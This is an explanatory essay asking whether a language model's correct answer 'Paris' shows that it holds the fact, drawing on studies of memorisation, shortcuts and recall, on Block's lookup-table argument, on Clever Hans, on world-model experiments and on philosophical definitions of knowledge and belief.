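# Does a Correct Answer Show That a Language Model Knows a Fact? The Capital-of-France Example

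## What happens when a model answers "Paris"

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many people use them to look up facts. When a user asks for the capital of France, any current assistant answers "Paris". The answer is correct, but what it shows about the model is less clear. The model may contain the fact in an organised form that it also uses to answer other questions about France, or it may only reproduce a pattern of words that happens to be correct. *Holding a fact* is a neutral term for what is in dispute, because it leaves open whether a model can know or believe anything.

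### From the question to the word

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes how a chat assistant answers a factual question. Its example is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but the steps are the same for the capital of France. The software first builds a prompt by putting a system prompt and any earlier conversation before the user's question. The system prompt is a text in which the developer sets out the assistant's role, and the user does not normally see it. The software then splits the full prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of several hundred numbers or more. A neural network processes these lists through its layers and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the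 model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

*Generating text*, a chapter of an online guide to building a language model, describes a small model with 20 layers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model assigns "Paris" a probability of about 98 percent, and the five most likely tokens together receive just over 99 percent. The method of choosing a token therefore hardly affects the answer. Greedy search, which Suchanek defines in *An Introduction to Large Language Models* as always taking the most likely word, gives "Paris" every time, and a random draw at the model's own probabilities gives it about 98 times in 100. The method could matter a good deal for a less well-known capital. An evaluator who sees only the chosen word cannot tell whether the model assigned it a probability of 98 percent or 30 percent.

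A model's *parameters* are numbers that are set during training and store whatever the model has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The *activations* are numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they differ with every prompt. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can pick up something new from a prompt, but this changes only the activations, so the new information is gone when the conversation ends. Asking whether a model holds a fact therefore normally means asking about its parameters.

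Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly, solely to make the true next token more probable. Pages about France often put "capital" and "Paris" close together, so a model that reduces its errors on such pages will come to give "Paris" a high probability in the right place.

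A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may follow a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or with a question about the capital of Spain, because quiz pages contain both patterns. When a user told one early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. They then train it further to give responses that human or automated judges prefer and to solve problems whose answers a program can check. For a fact as common as the capital of France, the stages after pretraining probably change the form of the reply more than its content. They may still affect the content, since the instruction data also contain factual questions with their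 answers.

### Four routes to the same word

Researchers usually write such a fact as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, in this case (France, capital, Paris). A model given the subject and the relation can produce the object in at least four ways.

A model can answer "Paris" by copying the word from the prompt. Experimenters have studied copying by putting false capitals into prompts, so that a copied answer is easy to recognize. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) paired every country with the capitals of other countries, for example stating that London is the capital of Poland, and recorded whether the model then produced London or Warsaw. One model, Pythia-1.4b, produced the false capital less often when the place names were frequent ones, so France should be among the harder countries to mislead it about.

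Even so, the effect across a whole list of countries is large. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) used the same kind of material to test small open models. Three of them (Gemma-2b, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) named the right capital 94 to 95 percent of the time when the prompt contained nothing misleading. Their accuracy fell to between 15 and 22 percent after a single false sentence, such as one saying that the capital of France is Beijing, and to about one percent or less after a fluent false paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a similar effect across 31 models, though its size varies a lot. Replacing a one-line falsehood with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false capital in every model, by a median of 0.19 and a range of 0.01 to 0.57.

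When the prompt contains the true capital, a model can answer "Paris" by copying or by remembering, and the output doesn't show which. This is normally the case for a chat assistant with web access, which calls a search engine and has the results added to its prompt before it answers. An evaluator should therefore first check that search tools are off, then make sure that no attached document, earlier message or system prompt supplies the answer. Otherwise, "Paris" is evidence only that the model can copy from its prompt, not that its parameters contain the capital of France.

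Telling the model to ignore the supplied text works much less well than removing it. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to answer from memory alone, accuracy on capitals recovered to 51–84 percent after one false sentence, but only to 12–36 percent after a false paragraph.

A *closed-book question* is one that the model must answer without search tools or supplied documents. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who has to memorise the material before an exam, and a system with access to documents to one taking an open-book exam. An evaluator can enforce the closed-book condition most easily on an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, because the evaluator can run the model and control the entire prompt. It is harder to be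 sure that a consumer app meets the condition.

A model that answers "Paris" without a source text to consult could have reached the answer in three ways. First, it may be continuing a memorised sentence. "The capital of France is Paris" must appear very many times on the web, and a network could learn to finish that string as a person finishes a line of verse, without connecting France to Paris outside the familiar wording. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes in a footnote between memory for "an abstracted representation of the fact" and memory for an exact string.

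The model may instead be following a *shortcut*, a rule that often gives the right answer without using the fact. One such rule is to name the country's best-known city. This works for France, Japan and Egypt, but it fails for Australia and Turkey, where it gives Sydney and Istanbul instead of Canberra and Ankara. Saynova and colleagues describe several other shortcuts from earlier research. A model may make a person called Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. It may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" so often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is. Researchers have to measure how often models rely on such shortcuts.

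The remaining route is *recall*, in which the model produces the answer from a stored association between the subject (France), the relation (capital) and the object (Paris). The answer then depends on both the country and the property asked about. The same process should lead to Berlin if Germany replaces France, and to the euro if "currency" replaces "capital". Most people have recall in mind when they say that a model has learned a fact, but it is still a fairly modest achievement, because a stored link from France to Paris need not connect to anything else about either.

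The division into four is an evaluator's, and the network may not follow it, so a correct answer may have more than one source. A probability of 98 percent can be the sum of several influences, some from a familiar string and some from a stored association. Li and colleagues found something similar for copying and memory in attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Earlier work had sorted heads into those that promote the remembered answer and those that promote the answer in the prompt. But when Li and colleagues tested Gemma, two of the four heads that most promoted a false capital after a single sentence had the opposite effect after a false paragraph.

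### How a correct answer came to count as knowledge

The practice of inferring knowledge from correct answers took its present form when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database of fact triples that people build with much labour. For their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), they wrote one template by hand for each relation to turn each triple into a sentence with a blank for the object, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and the main score is the share of facts for which it ranks the right word first. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it successfully fills the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact.

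The best model in the study was BERT-large, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. It filled 32.3 percent of the blanks correctly across 41 relations from the database Wikidata. On relations that pair each subject with a single object of its own, such as the paper's example, "capital of", it reached 74.5 percent. Petroni and colleagues also computed what a system would score if it gave the same most frequent objects for every subject. It would score 22 percent over all 41 relations, not far below BERT-large, but less than 2 percent on the one-to-one relations, since a city that is right for one country is wrong for the rest. Capitals are thus a favourable case for the test, because such crude guessing scores almost nothing. The comparison does not rule out the best-known-city rule, which gives a different answer for each country.

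The paper is more cautious than its definition suggests. BERT-large also did well on birthplaces and places of death, but the paper warns that "this does not mean it does so for the right reasons", because the model could have learned which names tend to occur together. The scores could also understate what a model knows, since it might fail on one template and succeed on another, so the paper treats them as a lower bound.

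Roberts and colleagues reached a similar position through closed-book testing. They trained versions of a model called T5 to answer trivia questions with no documents to consult, and took the scores as a measure of how much knowledge the parameters held. On one quiz collection, TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1 for the version with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for the one with 11 billion. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) explains the reasoning, which is that a model can do well on such questions "only if it can store the factual knowledge in its pretrained parameters". The argument does show that whatever produced "Paris" in response to the bare question came from the parameters. But a memorised sentence or a shortcut would also be in the parameters, and the argument gives no reason to think the answer came from a stored fact rather than one of these.

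Much of the later literature still adopted the LAMA protocol. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) list many studies that follow it, including work on how models retrieve facts and how to edit those facts. They also note that the protocol requires a model to answer correctly for only one wording. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin therefore counts as knowing the capital, even if it answers Hamburg when the prompt is worded differently.

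A survey from the same year wrote the inference down as a formula. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, start from a piece of knowledge and a record that expresses it, which for France could be the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Remove the key information, here "Paris", and give the model what remains. Collect every acceptable form of the answer into a set. If the model's output belongs to that set, then the model "masters" the piece of knowledge. In symbols, with *t* for the output, **T** for the set of correct answers, *F* for the model and *k* for the knowledge:

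(*t* ∈ **T**) ⇒ (*F* masters *k*)

The survey's example is the president of the United States in 2024, for which "Biden" and "Joe Biden" both belong to the set. Getting the set right is hard. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that their automatic scoring had marked as wrong, only 62 percent were real errors. In the other cases, the model had phrased a right answer differently or given one missing from the key, or the question had no answer without further context. "Paris" avoids these problems, which is partly why it makes a good example.

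Under the formula, a single correct answer is enough to show that the model has mastered the fact, but a wrong answer doesn't show that it hasn't. Removing "Paris" from the record rules out copying, provided that nothing else in the prompt supplies it, but the formula sets no condition on how the model gets from the incomplete record to the answer. The model could satisfy it equally well by reproducing a memorised sentence, using a shortcut or recalling the fact. Wang and colleagues present the step from output to mastery as a hypothesis, and Jurafsky and Martin call accuracy on questions only "a useful proxy" for factual knowledge, which it is to the extent that accuracy and knowledge go together. An evaluator would therefore need more evidence than the answer "Paris" to conclude that the model holds the triple (France, capital, Paris).

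## Why a correct answer does not prove a coherent representation

Under Wang and colleagues' formula, an evaluator concludes directly from the answer "Paris" that the model has mastered the fact. There is a usual objection to this inference.

1. Different internal organisations can produce the same output.
2. Only some of those organisations amount to a coherent representation of the fact.
3. So the output alone does not prove that the model has a coherent representation.

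A model with a coherent representation of the capital of France would use the same stored information whenever the fact mattered, so its answers about France, Paris and capitals would be consistent. A memorised sentence helps only when the prompt closely matches its wording. The philosopher Martin Davies draws a similar distinction between tacitly knowing a rule and merely conforming to it.

A correct answer does not prove a coherent representation if a system without one could give the same answer. This is easy to see for a single word, since a model could produce "Paris" by copying it, repeating a memorised sentence or naming the country's best-known city. It is less obvious for longer tests. An evaluator might think that a system able to answer any question, about France or anything else, would have to represent the facts coherently.

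### A lookup table and a horse

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even this would not be enough. Block was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The number of conversations that a person could type out in an hour is enormous but finite. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers picks out the ones in which one party always replies sensibly and records them on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

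The machine gives a sensible reply every time, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. He compares it to a chess player who does brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

Such a machine would also name the capital of France. Some of its recordings would open with the question, and others would reach it after ten minutes of talk about the weather. But nothing connects the "Paris" in one recording with the "Paris" in another. If France moved its capital, the programmers would have to find and replace every recording that gives the old answer.

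Block claims only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence. He allows that Martians with a very different psychology from ours could be intelligent, so a language model's unfamiliar design does not by itself count against its intelligence. At least one philosophical reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's reading of the example and holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, whatever its inner processes. The argument about "Paris" does not depend on settling that dispute. Block needs a machine that behaves faultlessly under every possible question without thinking, while an evaluator only needs to accept that a system can do well on a particular test without a coherent representation behind its answers.

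A horse called Hans is a famous real case of this. In Berlin in 1904, he tapped out the answers to sums, read numbers from cards and identified musical notes. Thousands of people watched without spotting a signal, and Hans answered strangers even when his owner, Mr von Osten, was away. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the right number in 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the number card, and in 8 percent of 49 trials when nobody had. To test sums, two people each whispered a number to the horse. Hans got 29 of 31 right when they knew the total, and 3 of 31 when neither knew the other's number.

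Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse was right in 89 percent of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of those in which he certainly could not. The questioners were signaling him unknowingly. After asking, they bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a tiny amount, and he stopped.

Pfungst worked out how Hans got his answers from the horse's behaviour alone, by changing one condition at a time. No such test would expose Block's machine, because Block designed it to pass them all. Real systems that get their answers in the wrong way are probably more like Hans and fail once an evaluator removes whatever they depend on. But it is hard to know what to remove. The commission watched for the signals that circus trainers use and missed the smaller one that Hans was responding to.

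### Good directions from a poor map

Researchers have since built small models for which they know exactly what a coherent representation would have to contain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east, and the models learned to predict the next direction. The street plan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, another on "noisy" shortest routes, found after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and another on random walks.

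The models then received start and destination pairs that had not appeared in training. They produced drivable routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. When tested only on whether the next turn was legal, all three models scored nearly 100 percent. Most people would assume that a driver who did this well knew the streets.

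Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a coherent representation. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

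Their own tests treat the city as a finite set of states, each made up of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. A model recovers the city if, for every state *q* and every route *s* that leads to it,

*L*<sub>model</sub>(*s*) = *L*<sub>city</sub>(*q*)

Here *L*<sub>city</sub>(*q*) is the set of continuations that the streets allow from state *q*, and *L*<sub>model</sub>(*s*) is the set that the model can generate after route *s*. In practice, the researchers count a turn as one the model can generate if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent. A model that was right about every next turn in every state would satisfy the definition, but a model that is right about nearly every turn may still be far from satisfying it.

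To measure how far off, Vafa and colleagues use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems of this kind. It states that for any two different states there is some continuation that only one of them allows. The continuation may be many steps long, in which case a test of single turns will miss it. They derive two tests from this:

- **Compression** uses two routes that bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. The streets ahead are identical, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
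- **Distinction** uses two routes that lead to different states. The researchers collect the minimal continuations that are possible from one state and impossible from the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after one route and not the other. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes that exist in the real city.

In a further test, they gave each turn the model chose a small chance of being replaced with a random legal one, as if a road were closed. The model then had to carry on to the destination from there.

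| Routes used in training | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

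All three models perform the same on legal turns and nearly the same on journeys without detours. But a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step made about a third of the routes invalid for the model trained on shortest paths, and nearly half for the noisy version. The model trained on random walks handled detours much better, with 74 percent of its routes still valid when three turns in four were detours, but it failed the compression test half the time.

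The researchers also drew a map from this sturdier model's routes. It had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they added random errors to routes from the true map, at the model's own error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real streets.

General language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The compression score means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Compression scores for the eight models tested ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

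*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) complicates the earlier Manhattan result. Inside the model trained on random walks, the researchers found a "highly faithful internal map" of the city. By intervening on the model's activations, they established that it uses this map to navigate. They point out that a map reconstructed from a model's outputs can look wrong either because the internal map is bad or because the model fails to locate itself on a good one. So neither a correct answer nor a wrong one proves whether the model has a coherent representation.

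The finding is about the model that handled rare detours, not the two that failed on them, but it does change what the experiment shows. The tests by Vafa and colleagues measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with a single street plan. They show clearly that near-perfect directions do not guarantee such consistency, but they do not establish what the model stores internally.

The training objective also affects the result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random-walk routes but also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. The reconstructed map was closer to the real one than the map from ordinary next-token training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in physics. Models trained on orbits predicted them well but consistently failed to apply Newtonian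 mechanics when adapted to new physics problems. They behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

### Why exams work for people

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption is reasonable for people and why it may not be for models. People could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few, and their mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every example wrong in the same way. An exam can therefore be short, as long as nobody with a common misunderstanding could pass it.

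Their formal version starts from the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each string valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings *S* such that

if *f* ∈ *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

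A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the whole concept right, but this guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*<sub>h</sub>, the ones people might hold. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people do not, a model can answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the cases it then gets wrong *potemkins*, after the sham villages. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own lines did not rhyme.

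The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 both for producing an example under constraints and for editing one so that it did or did not fit the concept. The two 0.40 figures are ordinary error rates. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled that error rate to make 1.0 stand for chance. The models actually misclassified about 27 or 28 percent of the examples.

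The researchers also tested whether each model had a slightly wrong but consistent idea of the concepts. They had the model produce examples and counterexamples, then asked it in a separate query whether each one fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, so its greater consistency did not make it reliable at using the concepts.

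An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so people may have potemkins too. This is a serious gap, because the argument depends on the contrast with people, and Mancoridis and colleagues support that contrast only with selected examples of mistakes that they think no person would make. The critique also objects that doubling inflates the rates. This is fair for classification, but the critique also halves the other two columns, which the study had not doubled. Even with its lower figures, it accepts that the models generalised poorly.

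The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates do not describe the assistants available at the end of 2026. There appears to be no direct replication on newer models, but similar gaps keep turning up:

- *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could use what they had recognised about a character's state of mind. A Llama model identified the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but was right on only 27.5 percent of the questions that required applying it. The gap varied widely between models, and some of the failures disappeared with help in the prompt or further training.
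- *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term was in the wrong context, but could not reliably judge definitions and sometimes rejected correct ones.
- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes out the right algorithm for a problem and then does not follow it.

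None of this applies directly to the capital of France. Mancoridis and colleagues exclude bare facts, such as Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809, from their framework. A concept in their framework is a set of rules for sorting cases, and a date of birth isn't a rule of that kind. "Paris is the capital of France" is a bare fact in the same sense, so a model can't have a potemkin understanding of it.

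"Capital" on its own, however, is a concept. Someone who understands it can explain why Sydney is not Australia's capital, or why Amsterdam is the Dutch capital although the government sits in The Hague. People who misunderstand it often name a country's best-known city, and an examiner can detect this by asking about Australia and Turkey. A model might answer correctly for both countries and still make mistakes that no examiner would think to test for. It would then give the right answer for France without a sound grasp of the relation in the triple (France, capital, Paris). For bare facts as well as concepts, an evaluator can infer a lot from a few answers only by knowing what mistakes the respondent tends to make, and researchers still know little about this for language models.

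### How much the argument defeats

One reply is that no table could cover the questions that models now answer. Block considered this objection and did the arithmetic. Suppose there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. The tape would have to hold 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough for an argument against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help much in assessing a real model. By the same figures, there are about 2,500 meaningful 20-word sentences for every parameter of Llama 3.1 405B, and far more possible conversations than sentences, so the model can't in general be looking up whole conversations.

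Experiments on small models support the same conclusion. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how Charles Jin trained a model on simple robot-control programs until it wrote correct ones for more than 90 percent of prompts. Jin's tests of its internal states suggested that it was tracking the robot's position and direction, which a lookup table would not need to do.

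But a model could use a lookup table for some questions and other methods for the rest. A list of some 200 countries and their capitals would take up almost no room in a network of that size, and France is among the entries most likely to be included. Block foresaw a hybrid machine with a modest store of recorded conversations and a set of tricks for everything else. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, interviewed by Communications of the ACM, thinks language models build partial models of the world that work alongside shallower heuristics. A table for capitals is therefore quite possible, even though the size of the task is evidence against a table for everything. The reply also depends on how much the machine can store, which is a fact about its internals, so anyone who gives that reply is no longer relying on the output alone.

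The same doubt applies to people. A child who says "Paris" may be repeating a line from a song, and nobody examines the child's brain before marking the answer. Block discusses a version of this point and replies that both common sense and experimental psychology give strong evidence against the idea that people work by searching recorded conversations. Because of this background evidence about people, an evaluator might reasonably infer more from a child's answer than from a model's. But that doesn't justify demanding proof from the model, since the child's answer isn't proof either.

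The simplest explanation of why a model answers "Paris" may be that Paris is the capital, but this does not show how the model stores the answer. The model answers "Paris" because its training text pairs France with Paris, and people wrote the text that way because the French government is there. If the government were in Lyon, the model would answer "Lyon". This is a good reason to think that the answer is not an accident. However, the same explanation also covers why a printed atlas is correct, and it fits a memorised sentence as well as a stored association.

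Simplicity is a better guide to how a model produces its answers when there are many answers to explain. Suppose a model correctly names the capitals of 190 countries, including Canberra and Ankara, across several wordings of the question. One stored association per country would explain all of these answers, whereas memorised sentences would have to cover each wording separately, and a rule of naming the best-known city would need a long list of exceptions. For France alone, a memorised sentence is at least as simple an explanation as a stored association.

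So the argument shows that a correct answer is not proof, but its premises establish only that some other mechanism could have produced "Paris", not how likely that is. The people who watched Hans tap eight times for a card with an 8 on it did have some evidence that he could read numbers, because a horse that could read them would have done the same. But they had no reason to think that a horse that couldn't read them would have done anything else, and Pfungst's trials showed that it need not. Similarly, "Paris" is evidence that a model holds the fact to the extent that a model without it would probably have answered differently, which an evaluator can quantify.

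## Choosing what will count as holding the fact

An evaluator has to define what having the fact involves before estimating how a model without it would have answered. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to every wording of the question, but agrees when a user says that the capital is Lyon. Whether it holds the fact depends on the definition, so it is best to pick one before testing.

### Five definitions of knowledge

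Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models, taking them from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Most of the five start from belief. In the basic sense they use, a model *believes* a proposition *p* if it has high confidence in *p* compared with the alternatives. So a model that is much more confident in Paris than in Lyon or Marseille believes that Paris is the capital of France.

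There are several ways to measure confidence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose giving the model the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, *as*(*p*), and all those that amount to no, *ds*(*p*). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

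If a model gives 60 percent of its probability to "yes", 2 percent to "no" and the rest to evasive replies, its credence is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. A model that says "yes" to everything would score just as high for Lyon, so an evaluator should ask the same question about other cities.

Fierro and colleagues also define a stricter kind of belief, *belief*<sup>+</sup>, which has three conditions:

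1. The model believes *p*.
2. The model believes every proposition that follows logically from *p*.
3. The model believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

The stricter version comes from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a belief can exist only within a system of related beliefs. A lucky guess isn't part of such a system, so it isn't a belief.

The five definitions of knowledge, with the philosophers they draw on, are:

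- *tb-knowledge* (Sartwell): *p* is true and the model believes<sup>+</sup> it.
- *j-knowledge* (Robert Nozick): *p* is true, the model believes it in the basic sense, and there is a justification for the belief.
- *g-knowledge* (Timothy Williamson): the model has *p* in its "knowledge bank". Williamson treats knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it.
- *v-knowledge* (Linda Zagzebski): *p* is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief aims only at truth.
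- *p-knowledge* (J. L. Austin): a looser form of tb-knowledge, in which the model only has to be right about relevant consequences, and only with high probability, such as 95 percent.

A single answer of "Paris" is enough for g-knowledge if the knowledge bank is whatever the model says. Fierro and colleagues advise against this reading because it makes knowing a fact the same as asserting it. For tb-knowledge, "Paris" is evidence for the first condition of belief<sup>+</sup> but not for the other two. The model would also have to deny that Lyon is the capital, accept that France has a capital, and so on without end. Nobody meets this standard in full, since a person who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. In practice, an evaluator can only test a sample of consequences, which makes tb-knowledge much more like p-knowledge than the definitions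 suggest.

Fierro and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ by testing whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, knows that platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are, and that they have fur, as mammals should. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, which violates the third condition of belief<sup>+</sup>, so the model does not tb-know that platypuses are mammals.

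When asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and reached the right conclusion. The steps were correct, so the model j-knows the fact. The model also p-knows the fact, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and would rarely lead to a wrong prediction.

Failing the model on tb-knowledge seems harsh. Most people who say that mammals don't lay eggs would allow for exceptions, as they would if they said that birds fly. In its longer explanation, the model wrote that platypuses lay eggs, unlike "most other mammals", so its claim about mammals may have allowed for exceptions too. Asking whether *any* mammals lay eggs might have produced consistent answers. The capital of France is an easier case because a statement about one country leaves less room for exceptions.

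The pass on j-knowledge is also open to doubt. Checking the steps of an explanation shows that the reasons are good, but not that they produced the answer. There is also little to reason from, because a country's capital is mostly something one has to be told. Fierro and colleagues also allow an evaluator to justify a belief by tracing it to training text that clearly states the fact. "Paris" would surely pass that test, but so would a memorised sentence, because it comes from such text. So j-knowledge doesn't separate recalling the fact from repeating a familiar string.

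V-knowledge is the definition that best excludes luck, but Fierro and colleagues say that how to test for it is an open question. Some researchers have begun to address this by discarding any answer that a model also gives when a critical part of the question is missing. If a model completes "The capital of" with "Paris" before France is mentioned, then its correct answer when France is included is weaker evidence that it knows the fact.

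Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The most widely accepted definition was v-knowledge, which nobody yet knows how to apply. On a five-point scale of agreement, 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists rated it 4 or 5.

The two groups differed more on whether language models have knowledge:

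| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Many of the doubters therefore object to the models they had seen by 2024 rather than to the idea itself. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, in two small groups of roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. For brevity, the survey left out the requirement to believe every consequence, so it doesn't show what either group thinks of belief<sup>+</sup>.

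### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel avoids some of these difficulties by treating belief as something like a personality trait. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react in certain ways, whatever brain processes cause this. Likewise, believing that Paris is the capital of France means being disposed to say so, to go to Paris if you want to see the French capital, and to feel surprised by a map that marks Lyon as the capital.

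Feeling surprised is a conscious experience, and it is unclear whether language models have any. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, therefore defines *belief\** (pronounced "belief-star"), which leaves consciousness out. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when someone asks directly;
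- often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- commonly draws the conclusions that follow from it and its other beliefs\*, when those conclusions matter to the answer;
- keeps to all this unless it meets new evidence against the fact.

The conditions are deliberately vague. Schwitzgebel thinks a belief\* only needs to be good enough for the purpose at hand, which is also how people talk about each other's beliefs. Answering "Paris" once is one instance of the behaviour in the first condition.

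In 2023, Schwitzgebel tested GPT-4 by telling it that Nice was the capital of France. It kept contradicting him, and it used the right capital when suggesting places to visit for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. This test is easy to run and covers several of the conditions at once. His chemistry test went less well. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron, gave iron the wrong atomic number, listed the elements correctly, and ended with the right answer, cobalt, so a scorer who looked only at the last line would have marked it correct.

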